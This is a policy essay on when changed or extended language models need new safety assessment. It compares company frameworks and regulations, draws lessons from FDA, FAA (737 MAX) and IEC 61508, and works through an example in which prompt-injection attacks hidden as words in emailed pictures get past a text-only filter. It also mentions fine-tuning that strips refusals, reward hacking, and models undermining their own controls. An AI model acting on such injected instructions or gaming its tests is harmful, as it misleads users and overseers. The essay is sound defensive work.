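OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closest to covering an extension. It applies to new frontier models and to any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as significant new features, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This wording could cover a tool added without any training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this condition may change.

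Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a more numerical trigger in 2025. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance on risk-related tests had improved as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of improving a model's performance. The time limit was useful because many small improvements could otherwise add up without any one of them triggering an assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to Risk Reports every three to six months, with additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

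Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

All three frameworks focus on severe risks from capable models, and the triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend mainly on gains in capability. A model that gained no new ability but refused fewer harmful requests might not trigger a reassessment at either company. Both companies test refusals anyway, so the gap is in their commitments and not necessarily in their practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' commitments with a draft of the Code, measure by measure. Companies with similarly worded commitments may still treat the same extension differently,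 because each decides what "significant" or "meaningful" means.

### Three changes under the rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and operates in both Europe and California. It connects its best model to users' mailboxes without changing the weights. It also trains an adapter that lets a text-only model accept images. Suppose also that a small company downloads another developer's model, merges in a maths adapter and sells the result.

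| Rule | Email connector | Image adapter | Third-party merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full assessment before release if the change is material | The same | No duty unless the small company counts as a provider |
| Commission's compute test | Does not apply to the original developer | Does not apply to the original developer | Almost certainly below the threshold |
| AI Act, substantial modification (from December 2027) | Only for high-risk uses | Only for high-risk uses | Only for high-risk uses |
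| SB 53 | New report if the developer's own criteria call the change substantial | The same | Probably no duty |
| Company frameworks | Could trigger OpenAI's 2025 rule; elsewhere depends mainly on added capability | Depends mainly on added capability | No duty on the small company |

The RAISE Act would probably give much the same answers as SB 53.

The rules are most consistent when an extension clearly makes a model more dangerous. A result like OpenAI's higher biology rating for ChatGPT agent would trigger reassessment under the Code and all three frameworks. The rules differ more on the email connector, because a model that can be tricked into forwarding a bank statement may be no better at designing weapons or attacking computer networks. The Code lists additional tools as an example of a change that can call for reassessment, but the company still has to connect the danger to a systemic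 risk.

The biggest gap in these rules is models merged by third parties. A company selling Ma and colleagues' maths merge of Mistral-7B would probably not have had to test it under any of the rules, even though it complied with more harmful requests than the base model. The base model's developer could not have tested the merge either. The Code offers some indirect protection, because companies that sign it must make their safeguards robust enough for the way they distribute a model, including against fine-tuning attacks. Testing a downloadable model against these attacks will teach its developer something about how easily its refusals break, but not how a particular merge behaves.

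None of the rules explicitly requires a developer to rerun its old safety tests and show that the results have not got worse. The Code comes closest, because it requires companies to report how scores on their systemic-risk evaluations compare across versions, but it sets no limit on how far a score may fall. In a full assessment, the company decides whether the current risk is acceptable, so a model could become clearly less safe and still pass.

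### How much depends on "material"

The Code's glossary defines terms such as "appropriate" and "near miss" but not "material", so developers could disagree about when a full assessment is required. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 harmful requests with the mailbox connected, and the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points. If the developer regards any clear loss of refusals as material, it must complete a full assessment before launch, usually with outside evaluators. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. If the developer regards a change as material only when the model reaches a higher risk tier, it could launch the same day.

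A company may also need to test an extension to find out whether the change is material enough to require testing. The lighter tests in Measure 1.2 could solve this problem only if the company has made new tools a trigger point and runs the tests with the new tool connected. These lighter tests also don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, which mention adequate sample sizes and statistical power. A light test with 200 requests would probably miss a rise as small as the one Takehi and colleagues found in GPT-5.4, and the company could then conclude in good faith that nothing material had changed.

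A very strict definition would also cause problems, because developers change prompts and tools often and some of those changes make models safer. A month of full evaluation would have added little useful information and delayed the system prompt change that largely repaired Fable 5's regressions on suicide and self-harm. A better rule would require a quick comparison for every change, and a full assessment when the comparison gives a poor result or the extension creates a new way to cause serious harm.

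Companies could already avoid much of the argument by using the list of conditions in their Model Reports. Suppose a company writes before release that its safety case would no longer hold if the model could send messages on a user's behalf. Connecting the model to a mailbox would then meet a listed condition, which is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6. Because the change is deliberate, the company must complete the full assessment before users get the connector.

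## What a re-certification standard would need

Re-certification means making a new, documented decision to release a changed model, based on evidence about the changed version. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and industrial control software have long had to decide when a changed product needs new approval. A standard for language models could borrow much from these fields, including lessons from failures.

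### Three working models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the company makes them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, describes the process. The company submits a plan that describes each intended change, explains how the company will test it and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the company later makes a listed change and follows the plan, it needs no new application. If the change fails its test, the company has departed from the plan, and selling the changed device would generally be illegal.

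FDA also recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, which would expose a slow decline. The company must keep its test and training data separate. The plan should contain only a few specific changes, such as retraining on new patient data or accepting scans from another make of machine. None of them may alter the device's intended use. By that logic, a chat assistant that starts sending email for its user would need a new application.

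Aviation has a rule for changes that nobody planned at the start. FAA (2000), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, responded to a trend towards fewer new designs and more repeated changes to approved ones. The current text, eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, requires a manufacturer to show that the change and every area it affects meet today's requirements. Unaffected areas and changes the FAA considers not significant can stay under older requirements. The FAA must consider all previous relevant changes when judging significance. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

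The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a rule can fail. The FAA certified it in 2017 as a changed version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

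The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It also found that the process had worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, or with how new and existing systems worked together.

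Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive without consistently updating the safety analyses. Boeing also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they still applied. One assumption was that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, but the crews in the accidents did not. The FAA delegated a high proportion of approvals to Boeing's own staff and knew too little about MCAS to assess their work independently.

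The rule is still under revision. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) recommended a repeatable method for finding every area that a change affects. It also recommended clearly defining the assumptions behind a certificate and using a standard format to record which requirements the certificate is based on.

The third model is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. CASS (2024), a template for assessors who check software against the standard, lists the evidence they need after a change. Whoever requests the change must name the hazards it could affect. The team then carries out an impact analysis to identify the affected software and documents and determine how far back in the development process it must go. It retests the changed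 and affected modules and revalidates the complete system. It must also keep enough records to rebuild any earlier version.

### Where the analogies break down

IEC 61508 depends on a list of safety requirements precise enough to test, such as that an alarm must sound whenever the pressure passes a set value. CASS expects at least one test for each requirement. Nobody can write a complete list for a language model, because people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways and the right response often depends on who is asking and why. A developer can only estimate how often the model fails on requests like those in the test, so a standard for models has to use failure rates and margins.

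Measures of test coverage don't transfer to language models either. For software with higher safety ratings, CASS calls for tests that run every statement in the code, and for the top two ratings, every branch as well. In many language models, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, so testers could reach almost full coverage with a single prompt and learn very little about the model.

The most serious difference is that engineers can often separate the parts of ordinary software, while a model uses the same weights for refusing requests and for everything else. CASS calls for evidence that functions unrelated to safety cannot interfere with safety functions. A developer who has retrained a model can't provide that evidence. Training Llama 3 on 100 harmless examples, for instance, badly weakened its refusals. Developers should therefore assume that any change to the weights has affected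 everything the model does.

Some parts can still be isolated, such as language weights that stay frozen when a developer adds vision, or an email connector that is switched off and adds nothing to the model's input. A standard could accept the old test results in these cases because an engineer can verify that the parts are isolated by comparing the weights and the exact input.

### The elements of a standard

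A certificate should begin with an exact record of the weights, system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards and settings it covers. The same model name can refer to several combinations of these, and Fable's fallback to an older model showed that a change outside the main weights can greatly alter the results. The record should also list the assumptions behind the safety case. The developer has to keep old versions working so that it can run new tests on them.

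The standard would then need to classify changes by their effects rather than by the compute they use. Rewording a system prompt would call for a quick rerun of the old tests. Changing the weights, or adding an input or an action, would call for an impact analysis and a full rerun. If a change undermined an assumption behind the certificate, the developer would need to re-certify the model, with an independent check. A bad result in a quick rerun would move a change into a stricter class. In aviation, eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* goes further and requires a new certificate when a change is sufficiently extensive. The equivalent of such a change in AI would be a newly trained model.

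In the impact analysis, the developer would write down whether each old result still applies and why. The European Commission's Code allows reusing old results, but a written reason for each would make it harder to carry over an outdated assumption, as Boeing did.

The developer then switches on the new component, reruns the old tests whose results no longer apply, and adds tests for anything the model can now read or do that it couldn't before. The developer also has to test the components together, because the reviewers of the 737 MAX found that checking changes one at a time was not enough.

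The developer should set the margins before seeing any results and apply them to the last certified version, not just the previous update.

For the largest changes, someone outside the company should check the impact analysis, the limits and a sample of the tests. The developer knows the system best, but it loses money when a release is late. In aviation, delegating certification work to manufacturers depends on a regulator that understands the work well enough to question it, and the FAA did not understand MCAS that well.

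Finally, the standard should require monitoring after release, a way to withdraw the change and an expiry date for the certificate. Tests before release can't anticipate everything users and attackers will try, and old tests become less informative as attacks improve. The developer should practise withdrawing the change, including handling data the model has already collected.

### A worked example

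Suppose a developer certified a text assistant at launch and has not changed it since. The developer now wants to update it to accept pictures and to search, read, draft and send the user's email. The figures in this example are invented. The developer starts with the record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | New version, identified by a digital fingerprint; picture training changed the language weights |
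| Inputs | Text and still pictures from the user; text and pictures in email |
| Actions | Search, read, draft and send email; no deleting |
| Permission | The user approves every message before the assistant sends it |
| Instructions | Exact system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Safeguards | Filter for hidden instructions in written email; filter for harmful answers |
| Settings | Reasoning level and maximum number of steps |
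| Baseline | Launch version, still in working order |

The original certificate rested on the assumptions that the user supplies everything the assistant reads and that the assistant's answers have no effect until a person acts on them. The email connector makes both false, so the update needs re-certification no matter how little compute the developer used.

The next step is the impact analysis, which determines which earlier results still apply. The weights have changed, so none of the launch results on refusals apply, even for plain text. The email filter is a separate program that the developer already uses in another product. Its results on written messages still apply, but nobody has tested it on pictures. An audit of how securely the developer stores its weights also still applies.

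The developer then writes down its limits. On 3,200 harmful text requests, the 95 per cent interval for the rise in failures must stay below 1 percentage point. The limit for extra refusals of harmless requests is 2 points. There is no baseline for attacks through email, so the developer sets an absolute limit and requires 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed. This means that at most four of 10,000 test attacks can succeed.

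The number of attacks matters to the developer as well as to users. A test with only 3,000 attacks would have to fail an assistant after a single successful attack, so an assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.02 per cent would fail almost half the time. The same assistant would pass the larger test about 95 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume that the attacks are independent, so the developer should not count small variations on one attack as separate cases.

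| Test | Limit | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, plain chat | Rise below 1 point | −0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |
| Harmful text with a neutral picture | Rise below 1 point | −1.0 to 0.4 | Yes |
| Harmful text with the connector on | Rise below 1 point | −0.4 to 0.9 | Yes |
| Harmful text with both | Rise below 1 point | −0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |
| Harmless requests refused, with both | Rise below 2 points | −0.1 to 1.4 | Yes |
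| Attacks written in emails | At most 4 in 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Attacks in pictures uploaded to chat | At most 4 in 10,000 | 2 | Yes |
| Attacks in pictures inside emails | At most 4 in 10,000 | 137 | No |

The last result blocks the release. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly 14 times the limit. If a million users each received one such email a year, roughly 13,700 attacks would succeed. The filter checks an email's text but misses words inside pictures. The developer would have missed this if it had tested pictures only in chat and the connector only with written messages. Good results on the other tests can't compensate, because each limit covers a different kind of harm.

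The developer could repair the filter by making it read words in pictures, but would then have to test it on new attacks and check whether it now holds back harmless mail such as newsletters. A quicker option is to remove pictures from emails before they reach the assistant. But a user could still save a picture from an email and upload it to the chat while the connector is on, so the developer would have to test that route too.

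If the narrower version passes, the certificate covers only that version. It might expire after a year, or sooner if one of its assumptions fails. The developer would monitor how often users reject messages the assistant proposes to send, and would keep a switch that turns off the connector for everyone. Testers would try the switch before launch.

### Whether outsiders could do the checking

In 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, which makes an independent check look more practical. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as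 Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

Under these terms, a certifier could confirm that the record matches the product and that the developer set its limits before running the tests. But METR is assessing Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices in general, and the arrangement does not commit it to checking each new tool or connector.

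OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls.

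Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest match to a check on a regression suite. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can find weaknesses in the tests that outsiders who see only the scores would miss.

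NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations they have planned. A certifier could work within a limited scope if that scope covered everything in the certificate, but it could not verify a complete product after seeing only some of the alignment tests.

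Time is another constraint. OpenAI launched dots less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which left no room for a six-week review between the two launches. Reviewers could instead audit the company's test suite and methods once or twice a year, then spend a few days on the impact analysis and results for each major extension.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to see more than the final version of a model, because severe risks can arise while a company is still using the model internally and many risks depend on the controls around it. The second reason matters more for an extension, since a reviewer who receives only the final version cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover the new connector.

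A blocked release is also possible in practice. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Shelving it did not stop OpenAI from launching dots that month. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay because of alignment results. It is weaker evidence about extensions, since GPT-6.1 Astra was a new model and OpenAI made the decision itself. A company may find it easier to ignore a bad result when the change looks like a small feature.

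### Objections

Certification costs money and delays useful products. The worked example needs about 52,000 test runs. A large developer can manage that many, since OpenAI has replayed far more conversations in a single study. Skilled reviewers are scarcer than computing power. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

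Small companies could not pay for a full review of every change, so a standard that treated all changes alike would favour the largest developers. The standard should require full reviews only for extensions that could cause serious harm, and shared test suites could reduce the cost of testing the rest. Reviews would cause some delay, but in the worked example the safety benefit would justify it.

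Developers also change their products too often to certify each version. With advance plans like the FDA's, a reviewer could approve the tests and limits once for many routine updates. To keep small losses from adding up unchecked, the margin in the certificate should cover the combined loss from all later updates, and the developer should need a new certificate once that margin is used up. Frequent testing produces more false alarms, so the standard should let developers repeat a failed test on new cases, up to a number of times fixed in advance.

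Once a certificate matters commercially, developers will train their models to pass its tests. Keeping test data separate, as the FDA recommends, partly addresses this. A certifier could keep some test cases private and replace them regularly, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the prompts. Private cases will not help much if the developer knows how the certifier writes them. Reviewers also need to create new kinds of attack and compare the test results with what happens after release. A standard can reduce tuning to the test but probably can't eliminate it.

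A more serious worry is that people may trust a certified product more than the evidence justifies. The 737 MAX had a valid certificate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that in complex systems, compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". A certificate for an email assistant should therefore state which attacks the testers tried, how high the failure rate could still be given the results, and what nobody tested. Apollo Research obtained a similar agreement from OpenAI, allowing it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A "certified safe" badge would be worse than no badge if it persuaded users to stop checking what the assistant sends.

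Nobody can recall a model with downloadable weights. Its developer can publish a corrected version, and a hosting site can remove the old one, but existing copies will keep working. Expiry and rollback therefore have little effect on people who run the model themselves. A developer who plans to publish weights should test the model more thoroughly before release, including checking how easily a small amount of training removes its refusals. A company that later puts the model into an online product can certify that product, monitor it and switch it off, so the standard could apply there. The standard would do little about someone who merges two models and uses the result privately.
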